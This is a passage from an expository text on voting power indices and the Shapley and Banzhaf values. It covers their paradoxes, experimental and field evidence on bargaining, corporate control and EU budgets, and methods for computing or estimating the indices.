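Before the gift, the largest voter could win with the second voter or with all three small voters. Afterwards it can win only with the second voter, and its swings fall from nine to eight. The second voter's swings rise from seven to eight, while the three small voters each lose their only swing. The total therefore falls from 19 to 16. This is a larger proportional fall than the largest voter's own, so its normalised share rises from 9/19 to 8/16 even though it has lost influence.

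An index that adds up swings with fixed weights cannot fail in this way, because every swing the giver has after the gift is one it already had. If a coalition the giver might join contains the receiver, the gift increases the coalition's votes without the giver and leaves its votes with the giver unchanged. If the coalition doesn't contain the receiver, the gift leaves its votes without the giver unchanged and reduces its votes with the giver. Neither change can create a new swing for the giver. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, prove this for a voter's probability of being decisive under any pattern of voting, provided the pattern stays the same.

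The Johnston index passes in the table but fails elsewhere. In [18; 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest voter's Johnston index is 461/1386, slightly under a third. If that voter gives one vote to the voter with five, the three large voters all have six votes and a veto, and each has an index of exactly a third.

### Taking over another voter

Suppose one voter acquires another's votes, as when a shareholder buys out a smaller one. The buyer can still do everything it could do before, so its power should not fall. If the largest voter in [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] takes over a voter with one vote, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The largest voter's absolute Banzhaf index rises from 33/64 to 17/32, and its Shapley-Shubik index rises from 11/21 to 8/15, but its normalised Banzhaf index falls from 33/69 (47.8%) to 17/36 (47.2%).

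The cause is again the denominator, because the total grows by more than 4% while the buyer's own influence grows by only about 3%. A small voter is decisive only when the largest voter and all the other small voters are in favour and the second largest is against. This is twice as likely with one fewer small voter, so each remaining small voter's absolute index doubles from 1/64 to 1/32. Felsenthal and Machover grant that this much benefit to bystanders from a takeover may seem paradoxical, but they accept it as a fact. They also report that the Deegan-Packel, Johnston and Holler indices fail this test.

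Laruelle and Valenciano point out that the test describes a change of behaviour but models it as a change of voting rule. If the rule stays the same and voter 2 starts copying voter 1, voter 1's chance of being decisive can fall. In one of their examples, with three voters and majority rule, it falls from 3/4 to 1/4, because voter 3 often agrees with the other two and voter 1's single vote then doesn't matter. Yet voter 1 is better off, since it now always wins. The calculation holds voter 2's vote fixed while voter 1 changes its mind, which is wrong for a voter who in effect controls both votes.

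### Adding a veto

The Shapley-Shubik index passes both of those tests but can fail a third, which adds a voter whose consent is always necessary and changes nothing else. Felsenthal and Machover argued in their 1998 book that adding such a voter should not change the ratio between any two existing voters' power.

If such a voter is added to [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], the old voters still have 9, 7, 1, 1 and 1 swings, because each old swing still occurs when the newcomer is in favour. The ratio of the first two voters' Banzhaf indices therefore stays at 9:7 in either version of the index. Their Shapley-Shubik indices change from 11/20 and 6/20 to 11/30 and 5/30, so the ratio moves from 11:6 to 11:5.

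This is a special case of a test for legislatures with two chambers, in which the second chamber has a single member. In *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker (1998) require the ratio between the index values of two members of a chamber to be the same whether the chamber decides alone or needs the agreement of a second chamber that shares no members with it. They report that the Banzhaf index is the only known index that meets this condition, but Holler's index also meets it. Each minimal winning coalition of the whole legislature combines a minimal winning coalition from each chamber, so adding the second chamber multiplies the counts of everyone in the first by the same number.

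They also found that adding a single veto can reverse the order of two members under the Shapley-Shubik, Deegan-Packel and Johnston indices, which is harder to excuse than a change in the ratio. Suppose a bill passes if either of two committees approves it. The first committee has four members and needs three votes. The second has a chair with two votes and three ordinary members with one vote each, and also needs three votes. A member of the first committee has a Shapley-Shubik index of 39/420, and an ordinary member of the second has 44/420. If a president is then given a veto over all bills, the indices become 36/840 and 35/840, which puts the member of the first committee ahead. The Banzhaf ratio is 12:11 in favour of the first committee's member both before and after the veto is added.

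This may not be a fault, because Straffin's model of the Shapley-Shubik index contains a mechanism by which the new veto could help some old voters more than others. Felsenthal and Machover, quoted by Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, argue that there is "no reasonable mechanism" for this. In Straffin's model, all voters share one unknown probability of saying yes, so the new voter's consent is evidence that the bill is popular. In [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], the first voter has two swings that the second lacks, and both occur only when at least three of the other four voters say yes. These swings count for more once the bill is likely to be popular.

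Laruelle and Valenciano point out that if the two chambers vote independently, a member's chance of being decisive is the chance of being decisive in the member's own chamber times the chance that the other chamber approves. The second factor is the same for everyone in the chamber, so the ratios between members' chances cannot change. They can change without independence, and real chambers do not usually vote independently. The test is therefore good for measures meant to ignore all links between voters' opinions, but poor for measures that assume such links.

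Abizadeh and Vetta instead object that the test treats yes and no votes unequally. A new veto could do more harm to existing voters whose influence lies mainly in getting things passed. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each voter as much yes-power as no-power, and it still fails when they restrict the test to yes-power. Their correction matters for indices like their Recursive Measure, which gives partial credit to voters on the successful side who were not decisive.

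| Index | Giving votes away | Taking over a voter | Adding a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | passes | passes | fails |
| Absolute Banzhaf | passes | passes | passes |
| Normalised Banzhaf | fails | fails | passes |
| Johnston | fails | fails | fails |
| Deegan-Packel | fails | fails | fails |
| Holler | fails | fails | passes |

Holler and Napel (2004) give the same verdicts on the first two tests for every index here except Johnston's, which they leave out. None of the five indices whose values always add up to 1 passes every test.

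### Influence or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover explain these results by distinguishing a voter's influence over whether a bill passes, which they call I-power, from the voter's expected share of a fixed prize, which they call P-power.

The two notions assume different kinds of voter. The first votes on the merits of the bill and would vote the same way under any decision rule. The second wants to be on the winning side and collect as much as possible, so the rule affects both how they vote and what their vote can achieve. Coleman's example of the second was a party convention, where the delegations that back the winning candidate can expect rewards.

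Members of a committee with equal votes have more influence under majority rule than under unanimity, but their expected share of a prize is the same under both. Machover adds that someone who expects to disagree with everyone else would still prefer unanimity, and calls this the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome.

The absolute Banzhaf index also shows what a vote is worth to an outsider. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if the council [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] passes a bill and lose £1 million if it doesn't. The investor knows nothing about the members' views, so treats each vote as a coin toss. The bill then passes with probability 13/32, for an expected loss of £187,500. Buying A's vote and having it cast in favour would raise the probability to 3/4, for an expected gain of £500,000. The difference is £687,500, which is A's index of 11/16 times £1 million. This is probably the clearest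 case for the index as a measure of influence, if one accepts coin tosses as a description of ignorance.

A further test shows why the normalised Banzhaf index should not be used for prizes. Felsenthal and Machover proposed that a veto player's share should be at least 1/s if some coalition of s voters can win. In [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], the first voter has a veto and can win with just one partner, so its share should be at least 1/2. Its Shapley-Shubik index is 11/20, but its normalised Banzhaf index is only 9/19. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that the test concerns the price of a vote. Someone bribing the cheapest winning coalition would have to pay the first voter and one other, and would have no reason to pay the first voter less than the other. They therefore think the failure does not count against the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence.

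The case for using the Shapley-Shubik index to measure shares of a prize is weaker. Felsenthal and Machover call it the best candidate, but nobody has a convincing general theory of how more than two players bargain. The index also fails the added-veto test, which leads them to doubt whether the notion of a prize share is coherent at all. That doubt goes rather far, because a new veto player must also receive a share, and it isn't obvious that everyone else's share should shrink in the same proportion.

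### Shapley-Shubik as a measure of influence

Some dispute that the Shapley-Shubik index is only about prizes. Machover himself concedes that Straffin's model involves no payoffs or bargaining and works just as well for a secret ballot. He thinks the model justifies the index as a measure of actual influence among voters whose opinions are highly correlated, not of the influence that the rule alone confers. Laruelle and Valenciano treat the two indices more evenly, as the probability of being decisive under two different patterns of voting. They also doubt that tests should be used to choose between measures before anyone has said exactly what is being measured.

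Napel gives a defence that doesn't depend on correlated opinions. The Banzhaf index treats a bill as an outside proposal that members can only accept or reject. In practice, members often negotiate its contents first. If the most enthusiastic members agree first, the member who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those needed, so the others must make concessions to that member.

He also describes a version with policies on a line, such as tax rates. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers points closer to it. Under majority rule, the only policy that no other can beat is the favourite of the median voter, with voters weighted by their number of votes. If all voters draw their favourites independently from the same distribution, every order along the line is equally likely, and a voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that the outcome is exactly what that voter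 wanted. The indices add up to 1 because exactly one voter is the median, without any prize to divide. In a committee of five equal members, this probability is 1/5 and each member's chance of deciding a yes-or-no vote is 3/8, so the two numbers describe influence over different kinds of decision.

The change also matters for Penrose's problem of giving citizens in different constituencies equal influence. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, revisit it with an interval of policies instead of yes-or-no votes, and again get weights proportional to the square root of population when voters' preferences are independent. Napel reports that if people in the same constituency tend to want similar things, a delegate's Shapley-Shubik index approximates the chance that the constituency's median voter gets their way. In a constituency of n people, each citizen has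 a 1/n chance of being that median voter, so equal influence then requires indices proportional to population.

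## Experiments and field data

Election results can help show whether people in the same constituency tend to want similar things. Data can also show whether people consider the shares assigned by a value to be fair, whether bargaining ends near those shares, and whether a power index agrees with other evidence of who has influence.

Data on how people behave can refute a reason for using a value, but not an axiom itself. A company might adopt the Shapley value because it expects its partners to find it fair, and a political scientist might use an index to predict who gets what. Data could show that the partners find the value unfair or that the prediction is wrong. An axiom such as the null player property is a condition on rules, so someone who gives money to a null player has only failed to follow it.

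### What disinterested people consider fair

De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people to divide money among three recipients. The deciders had nothing at stake, since they received a dollar for each decision whatever they chose. They saw what each pair of recipients could earn and what all three could earn together, and then divided the three-person total. A recipient alone could earn nothing.

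The experiment at Brown University had three versions, each with the same seven games:

- **Trivia:** the recipients answered quiz questions to earn imaginary objects, such as shoes and bicycle parts, that had value only in combination. At the end, one randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients took home.
- **Luck:** the recipients got the same objects at random, without a quiz.
- **Musicians:** the recipients were three fictional musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio. The amounts were ten times as large, but nobody received them.

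There were 286 deciders. The analysis leaves out 12 of them, who divided the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were in the same position.

One of the seven games is the glove game, with a pair worth $40 (or $400 for the musicians). The deciders' average divisions all lie between equal division and the Shapley value:

| Division of the glove game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
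|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Trivia | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| Luck | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| Musicians | 54% | 22% | 23% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Core and nucleolus | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment required deciders to hand out the whole total, so it could not test efficiency. On average, their choices satisfied symmetry. They also satisfied monotonicity, since recipients got more when a coalition they belonged to became more productive.

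More surprisingly, the deciders mostly respected additivity, the axiom that critics have attacked most. One of the games changed the glove game by raising what the three recipients can earn together from $40 to $70, while every pair earned the same as before. If people would split a $30 bonus equally, additivity predicts an extra $10 for each recipient. In the trivia version, the average increases were $10.01, $10.15 and $9.84. Across the three versions, eight of the nine increases were statistically consistent with the prediction. This doesn't answer Luce and Raiffa's objection, because the deciders were not bargaining.

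Additivity also failed a second test in the musicians version. In a game worth $500, 21 of the 85 deciders chose $300, $100 and $100, the only division in the core. Additivity would have required them to give everything to the first musician in the glove game, but only five did. The others may have been reluctant to leave two people with nothing.

Most deciders violated the null player property. In a game where two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing, this null player received $11.34 on average in the trivia version and $13.00 in the luck version. In each version, 27% to 35% of deciders gave the null player nothing, and 26% to 51% split the money equally.

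Without the null player property, the other axioms still narrow the choice a good deal. De Clippel and Rozen prove that in three-player games where single players earn nothing, every efficient, symmetric and additive rule has the form

δ × Shapley value + (1 − δ) × equal division,

with the same number δ in every game. If δ is between 0 and 1, this is an egalitarian Shapley value. Their estimates of δ are 0.37 for trivia, 0.37 for luck and 0.61 for musicians, and the formula accounts for at least 97% of the variation in the average choices.

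That fit is a little less impressive than it sounds, because in four of the six unequal games a mixture of equal division and the nucleolus can give the same predictions. In those four games the core is a single point, the nucleolus, and the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between it and equal division, so a weight of 0.37 on the Shapley value is equivalent to a weight of 0.18 on the nucleolus. In the game with the null player, these weights give that player $12.64 under the Shapley mixture and $16.32 under the nucleolus mixture, and the observed $11.34 is clearly closer to the first.

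The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. De Clippel and Rozen sorted deciders by which of four weights on the Shapley value fitted their choices best:

| Weight on the Shapley value | Trivia | Luck | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal division) | 38% | 51% | 20% |
| 1/3 | 27% | 16% | 21% |
| 2/3 | 24% | 15% | 26% |
| 1 (Shapley value) | 5% | 11% | 20% |

The nucleolus or another egalitarian rule fitted the rest better. Few people in any version would have chosen the Shapley value itself, and about half of those in the luck version ignored what the pairs could earn.

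It seems odd that earning the objects made no difference compared with receiving them by luck. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that deciders may have treated the two cases alike because they knew neither how hard the quiz was nor how answers turned into earnings. The musicians version differs from the others in several ways, including the story, the size of the amounts and the lack of real payments, so it's hard to say which of these moved people towards the Shapley value. The weight depends on the setting, so anyone using the formula elsewhere would have to estimate the weight there.

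### Bargaining over votes

People bargaining for themselves gave strong players much more than the disinterested deciders did. In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) had 160 students at the University of Nottingham divide 120 points in small councils. Any member could propose a division at any time, and the first proposal with enough votes took effect. Each student played ten rounds, each with a different group, and their number of votes could change between rounds.

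There were three councils. In [5; 3, 2, 2], the member with three votes has a veto, and the winning coalitions are the same as in the glove game. In [4; 3, 2, 2], any two members win. In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], a fourth member with one vote has joined. The table gives the points of the member with three votes:

| | [5; 3, 2, 2] | [4; 3, 2, 2] | [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 120 | 40 | 40 |
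| Shapley-Shubik | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 72 | 40 | 50 |
| Share of votes | 51 | 51 | 45 |
| Observed, all ten rounds | 80.6 | 46.2 | 59.7 |
| Observed, last four rounds | 91.1 | 47.2 | 68.9 |

In the council with a veto, the strong member's average payoff over all rounds is almost exactly the Shapley value. This match is partly a coincidence, because the average includes the early rounds, when the payoff was still rising. The payoff then levelled off at about 91, or 76% of the points. Disinterested deciders gave the same position 44% to 54%, and the core predicts 100%.

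The experiment mainly tested whether a member can gain when someone new joins. When the game changed from [4; 3, 2, 2] to [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], the member with three votes gained 22 points in the last four rounds. When it changed from [5; 3, 2, 2] to [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], each member with two votes rose from 14.4 points to 25.1, because the member with three votes had lost its veto. The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices predict both gains, while the nucleolus predicts no change in the first case and vote shares predict a loss in both.

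The indices were much worse at predicting how much members earned. In the four-member council, the strong member earned more than all four predictions in each of the eight separate pools of students. The newcomer averaged 0.9 points in the last four rounds, although both indices predicted 10.

The records of which coalitions formed are also a test of the indices based on minimal winning coalitions. Across the three councils, 22 of 48 groups formed a minimal winning coalition in the first round and 41 of 48 did so in the last, so Riker's size principle describes experienced players fairly well. The Deegan-Packel index also assumes that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely and that their members share equally, and neither assumption fit the data well. The four-member council has three minimal winning coalitions. The one without the strong member formed only 8 times, while the two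 with the strong member formed 116 times between them. Only 36% of the minimal winning coalitions in this council shared equally, and in the council with a veto none did by the last round.

Felsenthal's index, which counts only the smallest winning coalitions, does better here. In the four-member council, it gives the strong member 60 points, the two middle members 30 each and the newcomer nothing, close to the averages over all rounds of 59.7, 27.3 and 5.6. But it also uses equal division in the council with a veto, so it gives the strong member 60 points there too, which is far too low.

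In these councils, a winning proposal was also a binding agreement on the division. In an experiment by Ke, greater voting power could become a disadvantage when players divided the prize only after their coalition had won, because weaker players feared that a strong partner would take too much. Any index that uses only the list of winning coalitions gives the same values in both situations.

### Procedures designed to produce the Shapley value

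Free bargaining leaves many things uncontrolled. In one of the earliest experiments, by Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering in 1954, even the players' positions around the table affected the result. Chessa and colleagues, who recount this experiment, instead tested two strict bargaining procedures, each with an equilibrium in which the average payoffs are the Shapley value. In Osaka, 80 students used Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, in which a player proposes a complete division, and 96 used Winter's, in which players take turns announcing what they want for themselves.

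The students played each of four four-player games twice. In one game, player 1 was a null player and the Shapley value was (0, 28.3, 30.8, 40.8). In another, it was (22.1, 23.75, 23.75, 30.4). One of the remaining games was the sum of these two, and the other was the second one doubled.

The theory predicts that all four players always reach an agreement, but they did so in 62% of groups with offers and 40% with demands, counting agreements that left out only the null player. Demands failed more often mainly because players settled too early. In 54 of 144 cases in the three games without a null player, the first player to speak left with a smaller coalition before the fourth had spoken. Average payoffs were therefore well below the Shapley value for most players. Failure to earn the full total accounts for more than half of the average squared distance from the Shapley value under both procedures.

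Among groups that reached a full agreement, payoffs were closer to the Shapley value when players made demands than when they made offers. With demands, no player's average payoff differed significantly from the Shapley value in three of the four games. With offers, the average payoffs of at least three of the four players differed significantly from it in every game, and payoffs were usually closer to equal division than to the equilibrium prediction. Unequal first offers were more likely to fail, and offers made after a rejection tended to be more equal.

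The result for demands calls for caution because it covers only the minority of groups that agreed, and in one of the three games only six did, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

The demand procedure produced averages near the Shapley value, but the players didn't behave as the theory predicts. In equilibrium, the first player claims their full marginal contribution, which is more than their Shapley value. Under the demand procedure, first players on average asked for slightly less than their Shapley value in all four games. Under the offer procedure, they claimed between 35% and 67% of the predicted advantage in three games and none of it in the fourth. Since the predicted behaviour didn't produce the demand procedure's averages, the procedure might well fail to give averages near the Shapley value in other games.

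Null players did much better with offers than with demands. When they went first, they proposed to keep an average of 35 out of 100 under the offer procedure, more than an equal share, but asked for only 16.5 under the demand procedure. The other players could leave them out and still earn everything, and in the groups with full agreement the null player always got nothing. Chessa and colleagues think that people are uncomfortable proposing zero for someone but willing to ignore that person's demand. Whether people respect the null player property depends on who has to speak first, so it is hard to infer a fixed principle of fairness from either result.

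### Who controls a company?

Voting records are poor evidence of power, because a shareholder with enough votes to win rarely has to use them. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), Leech therefore relied on studies of which shareholders control their companies. He calculated the Shapley-Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices for 444 large British companies in the mid-1980s, none of which had a majority owner.

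The records listed only holdings above 0.25% of the votes. Leech calculated each index twice, once as if the rest of the shares were in blocks of at most 0.25%, and once as if infinitely many tiny investors held them. These are results from the first calculation:

| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley-Shubik index of the largest | Normalised Banzhaf index of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
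| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The difference at Sun Life arises because one bloc holds a share w of the votes and many small voters hold the rest. In the limit, the bloc's Shapley-Shubik index is w/(1 − w), or 0.285 here, and its Banzhaf index is 1. At Liberty, the largest shareholder has a rival of equal size and so cannot decide the vote alone.

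Leech judged the indices by six criteria. The largest shareholder's index should vary with the distribution of votes, rise with that shareholder's votes and usually fall with those of the second largest. It should almost always be close to 1 if the largest holding is above 30%, often if it is between 20% and 30%, sometimes if it is between 15% and 20%, and virtually never if it is below 15%.

The thresholds come partly from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large American corporations in 1932. They examined press reports, Wall Street opinion and fights over shareholders' proxy votes, and concluded that about 20% of the votes was usually enough for "working control". The 30% threshold comes from the London Stock Exchange's rules, which defined a controlling shareholder as one with at least that share.

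| Largest holding | Companies | Should be close to 1 | Shapley-Shubik above 0.95 | Normalised Banzhaf above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | Almost always | 2 or 3 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | Almost always | 0 | 11 or 14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | Often | 0 | 4 or 10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | Sometimes | 0 | 0 or 3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | Virtually never | 0 | 0 |

Where two numbers appear, they reflect different treatments of the unrecorded shares. Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index should be rejected as a measure of shareholder power and that the data gave no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

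Leech's criteria largely determined this result before he looked at any company. He notes that the Shapley-Shubik index of the largest shareholder is at most about w/(1 − w), which is 0.43 for a 30% holding and reaches 0.95 only when the holding is almost 49%. No pattern of British share ownership could have made the index meet his criteria. The evidence against the index therefore comes from older research on control and from Leech's decision to equate "control" with an index close to 1. He had no separate information on who controlled these 444 companies.

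The Banzhaf index also does less well than Leech suggests. When the largest holding is above 30%, the index should almost always be close to 1, but it exceeds 0.95 in only 29 or 32 of 49 companies. Between 20% and 30% it should often be close to 1, but it exceeds 0.95 in at most 10 of 85. Large second shareholders explain some of the exceptions, as Leech expected, but in 38 of those 85 companies the second-largest holding was below 10%.

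His best evidence is the comparison between companies. The Shapley-Shubik index implies that the largest shareholders of Sun Life and Liberty were almost equally powerful, which is hard to believe. The Banzhaf index separates them clearly, although it can be very sensitive to what is assumed about small investors. At Berisford, the largest shareholder had 5.8% of the votes and a Banzhaf index of either 0.08 or 0.53, depending on that assumption.

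A simpler explanation for control with 20% of the votes is that most small shareholders don't vote. Leech mentions that company meetings are often poorly attended. If holders of less than 28% of the other shares had voted at Sun Life, the largest shareholder would have had a majority of the votes cast, and any of these indices would be 1. Control would then be little evidence of whether small investors vote like independent coin tosses. Data on turnout would help separate the two explanations.

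### Are elections like coin tosses?

Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the coin-toss model in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), using results from American and European elections. If n people vote by tossing fair coins, the standard deviation of the yes share is 1/(2√n). With a million voters this is 0.05 percentage points, so about 95% of elections would end with the winner below 50.1%, which is much closer than real elections are.

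Penrose's square-root rule depends on how the closeness of elections changes with the size of the electorate. If each of n voters decides by a coin toss, the chance of casting a decisive vote is proportional to 1/√n. Gelman and colleagues found that in real elections it is approximately proportional to 1/n. Large electorates produce close results only slightly more often than small ones, if at all. An exact tie is one of about n possible counts, so if the spread of vote shares is the same for electorates of every size, the chance of a tie is roughly proportional to 1/n.

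This finding implies that equal influence requires power in proportion to population, so the square-root rule gives too little power to large constituencies. It also undermines Banzhaf's claim that the Electoral College strongly favoured voters in large states such as New York, which relies on the assumption that large states have close elections far more often than they do.

Defenders of the index reply that it was never meant to predict elections. Felsenthal and Machover treat it as a measure of the power that the rules alone give each voter, and such a measure should ignore what people want and how they usually vote. A constitution may last for centuries, and its drafters cannot know which states will be evenly divided.

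The argument that a power index should ignore preferences is a good answer to the complaint that a voter in a safe seat has less influence than the index assigns. It is a weaker defence of the square-root rule, because ignoring preferences does not by itself imply that votes are independent coin tosses. A model in which each constituency has its own unknown probability of voting yes also favours no side or voter, and it makes the chance of being decisive 1/n in a constituency of n voters, as in the data. When two models are equally neutral about what people want, it seems reasonable to prefer the one that correctly predicts how close elections are, at least when the aim is to give real citizens equal influence.

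### Votes and money in the European Union

Tests on legislatures, several of which Leech lists, have had mixed results. In 1959 Riker found that deputies who changed party in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954 had not gained power as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index. In 1988 Steven Brams compared the US House and Senate by how their disagreements over bills ended, and the Banzhaf index fitted their relative power better than the Shapley-Shubik index.

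The European Union's budget looks like a better test, because member states divide real money. In *What Determines EU Decision Making?* (2004), Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén compared two explanations of who gets it: need, since most of the budget went to farming and poorer regions, and voting power in the Council of Ministers. They attributed at least 60% of spending to power and the rest to the budget's official aims. When they used power measures that allow for countries with similar preferences voting together, the share attributed to power rose to as much as 90%.

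These are large effects, but the jump from 60% to 90% shows that the estimate depends heavily on how power is measured. Need and voting power are also hard to separate. Ireland, Greece and Portugal were relatively poor for much of this period, and like other small countries they had many votes for their populations. If the statistics for farming and income miss part of what made a country eligible for money, a regression can wrongly attribute the difference to its votes.

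Vera Zaporozhets, María García-Valiñas and Sascha Kurz repeated the analysis with newer data in *Key Drivers of EU Budget Allocation* (2016). They also measured power by the nucleolus and found it a good alternative to the Shapley-Shubik index for explaining budget shares. In the Nottingham experiment, by contrast, the nucleolus did not predict the gain from enlargement. However, in councils with many members both measures are often close to the countries' shares of the votes, so the budget data are better evidence that votes bring countries money than that a particular formula describes how.

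Enlargements of the Union changed the existing members' power while leaving many of their votes the same, but Montero and colleagues point out two obstacles to using them as a cleaner test. Other parts of the legislative process usually change at the same time, and the benefits of membership are difficult to measure, with even accurate figures for net transfers hard to obtain. They therefore studied enlargement in a laboratory, where only the votes and the rule changed.

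## Exact computation, sampling and noisy worths

The Council of the European Union has 27 members and therefore about 134 million coalitions, which a computer can check one by one. But a game with 50 players has about 1.1 quadrillion coalitions, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

If nothing is known about a game's structure, an exact method needs the worth of every non-empty coalition. Each worth affects every player's Shapley value and Banzhaf value, positively if the coalition contains the player and negatively if not, so one missing worth leaves every player's value unknown.

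### Why counting swings is hard

Counting a voter's swings in a weighted voting game is #P-complete, even though a quota and the n voters' weights describe the whole game. The class #P ("sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A problem in this class is #P-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Most computer scientists doubt that any #P-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

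Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, credit the result for the Banzhaf index to Prasad and Kelly, and that for the Shapley-Shubik index to Deng and Papadimitriou. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, proved that deciding which of two weighted voting games gives a voter more power is also hard, at least as hard as any problem in NP.

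Luxembourg's position in the original EEC Council shows the source of the difficulty. Its single vote could matter only if some of the other countries had exactly 11 votes between them. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is a well-known hard problem, so it can be hard even to tell whether a voter is a null player. Estimating an index to within, say, a factor of two can also be hard, because it requires distinguishing zero from a tiny positive number.

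### Counting coalitions by their votes

These results allow for votes with very many digits. When the votes are small whole numbers, many coalitions have the same total and can be counted together. If each state votes as a block, the US Electoral College has about 2.3 quadrillion coalitions but only 539 possible totals. Irwin Mann and Shapley used this method in 1962 to calculate the states' power.

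Their tool is a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients count coalitions. Each voter with w votes contributes a factor (1 + x^w), where 1 stands for staying out and x^w for joining. In the council's shorter form [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the factors of the four voters other than A multiply to

(1 + x²)(1 + x)³ = 1 + 3x + 4x² + 4x³ + 3x⁴ + x⁵.

The term 4x³ means that four coalitions of these voters have three votes. A has three votes itself, so it has a swing when the others have 2, 3 or 4, which gives 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 swings. The other voters work the same way:

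| Voter | Coalitions of the others with 0, 1, 2, ... votes | Totals that give a swing | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| B | 1, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 1 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| C, D or E | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 |

Computing the Shapley-Shubik index also requires the number of members in each coalition. If each factor is (1 + yx^w), the power of y gives this number. For A, the terms with 2, 3 or 4 votes add up to y + 6y² + 4y³ when x is set to 1, so A has one swing with one other voter, six with two others and four with three.

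Kakimura and Terai multiply all the voters' factors once and then divide out one voter at a time. For n voters and a quota q, this reduces the number of steps needed to compute all the Banzhaf indices from the order of nq to the order of n + q log q. With 1,000 shareholders and a quota of a million votes, that is about a fiftieth of the work, ignoring constant factors. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the number of steps falls from the order of n²q to the order of nq log q.

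*Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives a polynomial-time method for the Banzhaf index when the number of different weights is bounded, even if voters have large numbers of votes. In the council, for instance, it matters only how many of C, D and E join, not which ones.

The same idea works for some votes with more than two options. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) applies it to groups of classifiers that vote on an item's label. For each possible top score h, every rival label contributes a factor A + Bt, where A counts the ways for that label to get fewer than h votes and B counts the ways to get exactly h. In the product of these factors, the exponent of t is the number of rival labels tied at h.

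### Random orders and random coalitions

When exact calculation takes too long, one can estimate the values by averaging a random sample of marginal contributions. Napel notes that Mann and Shapley used sampling for the Electoral College before they turned to generating functions. For the Shapley value, one draws a random order of arrival and records what each player adds. For the Banzhaf value, one tosses a fair coin to decide whether each of the other players joins, then records what player i adds to those who do.

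Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws needed. If m independent draws all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2mε²).

For this probability bound to be 5% with ε = 0.01, m must be ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400. The number of players doesn't affect m unless all their estimates must be that accurate at the same time, which takes about 41,500 random orders for 100 players. Reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies either number by 100.

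This is consistent with the hardness results, because an error of 0.01 is large for a player with little power. An elected member of the UN Security Council has a Shapley-Shubik index of about 0.0019. In 18,400 random orders, it would be the pivot about 34 times, with a standard deviation of about six. The typical error in the estimated index is about 0.0003, which is far below Hoeffding's worst-case bound but still about a sixth of the index.

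### One coalition for every player

A random order of the n players gives one sampled marginal contribution per player and requires computing n worths. The simple method for the Banzhaf value requires 2n worths, because each player needs a separate coalition, evaluated with and without that player. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2023) presents a method that uses every worth to estimate every player's value.

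A player's Banzhaf value is the average worth of all coalitions with the player minus the average worth of those without. So one can estimate every player's value from a single set of random coalitions by splitting the set into those two groups for each player. If ACD is drawn in the council, its worth of 1 goes into the "with" average for A, C and D and the "without" average for B and E.

This works because the coin tosses are independent, so whether player i joins is unrelated to who else does. Under the Shapley value's shared random probability, coalitions with player i tend to contain more of the others, and i would get credit for their contributions. If player 1 is a dictator and player 2 a null player, the difference between the averages for player 2 would be 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 instead of 0. Correcting this requires weights that depend on coalition size, which can make the estimates unstable.

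The plain difference also works for weighted Banzhaf values, in which every player joins with the same fixed probability, not necessarily 1/2. Li and Yu use it for these values in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), so Wang and Jia's statement that it works only for the Banzhaf value among semivalues is too strong.

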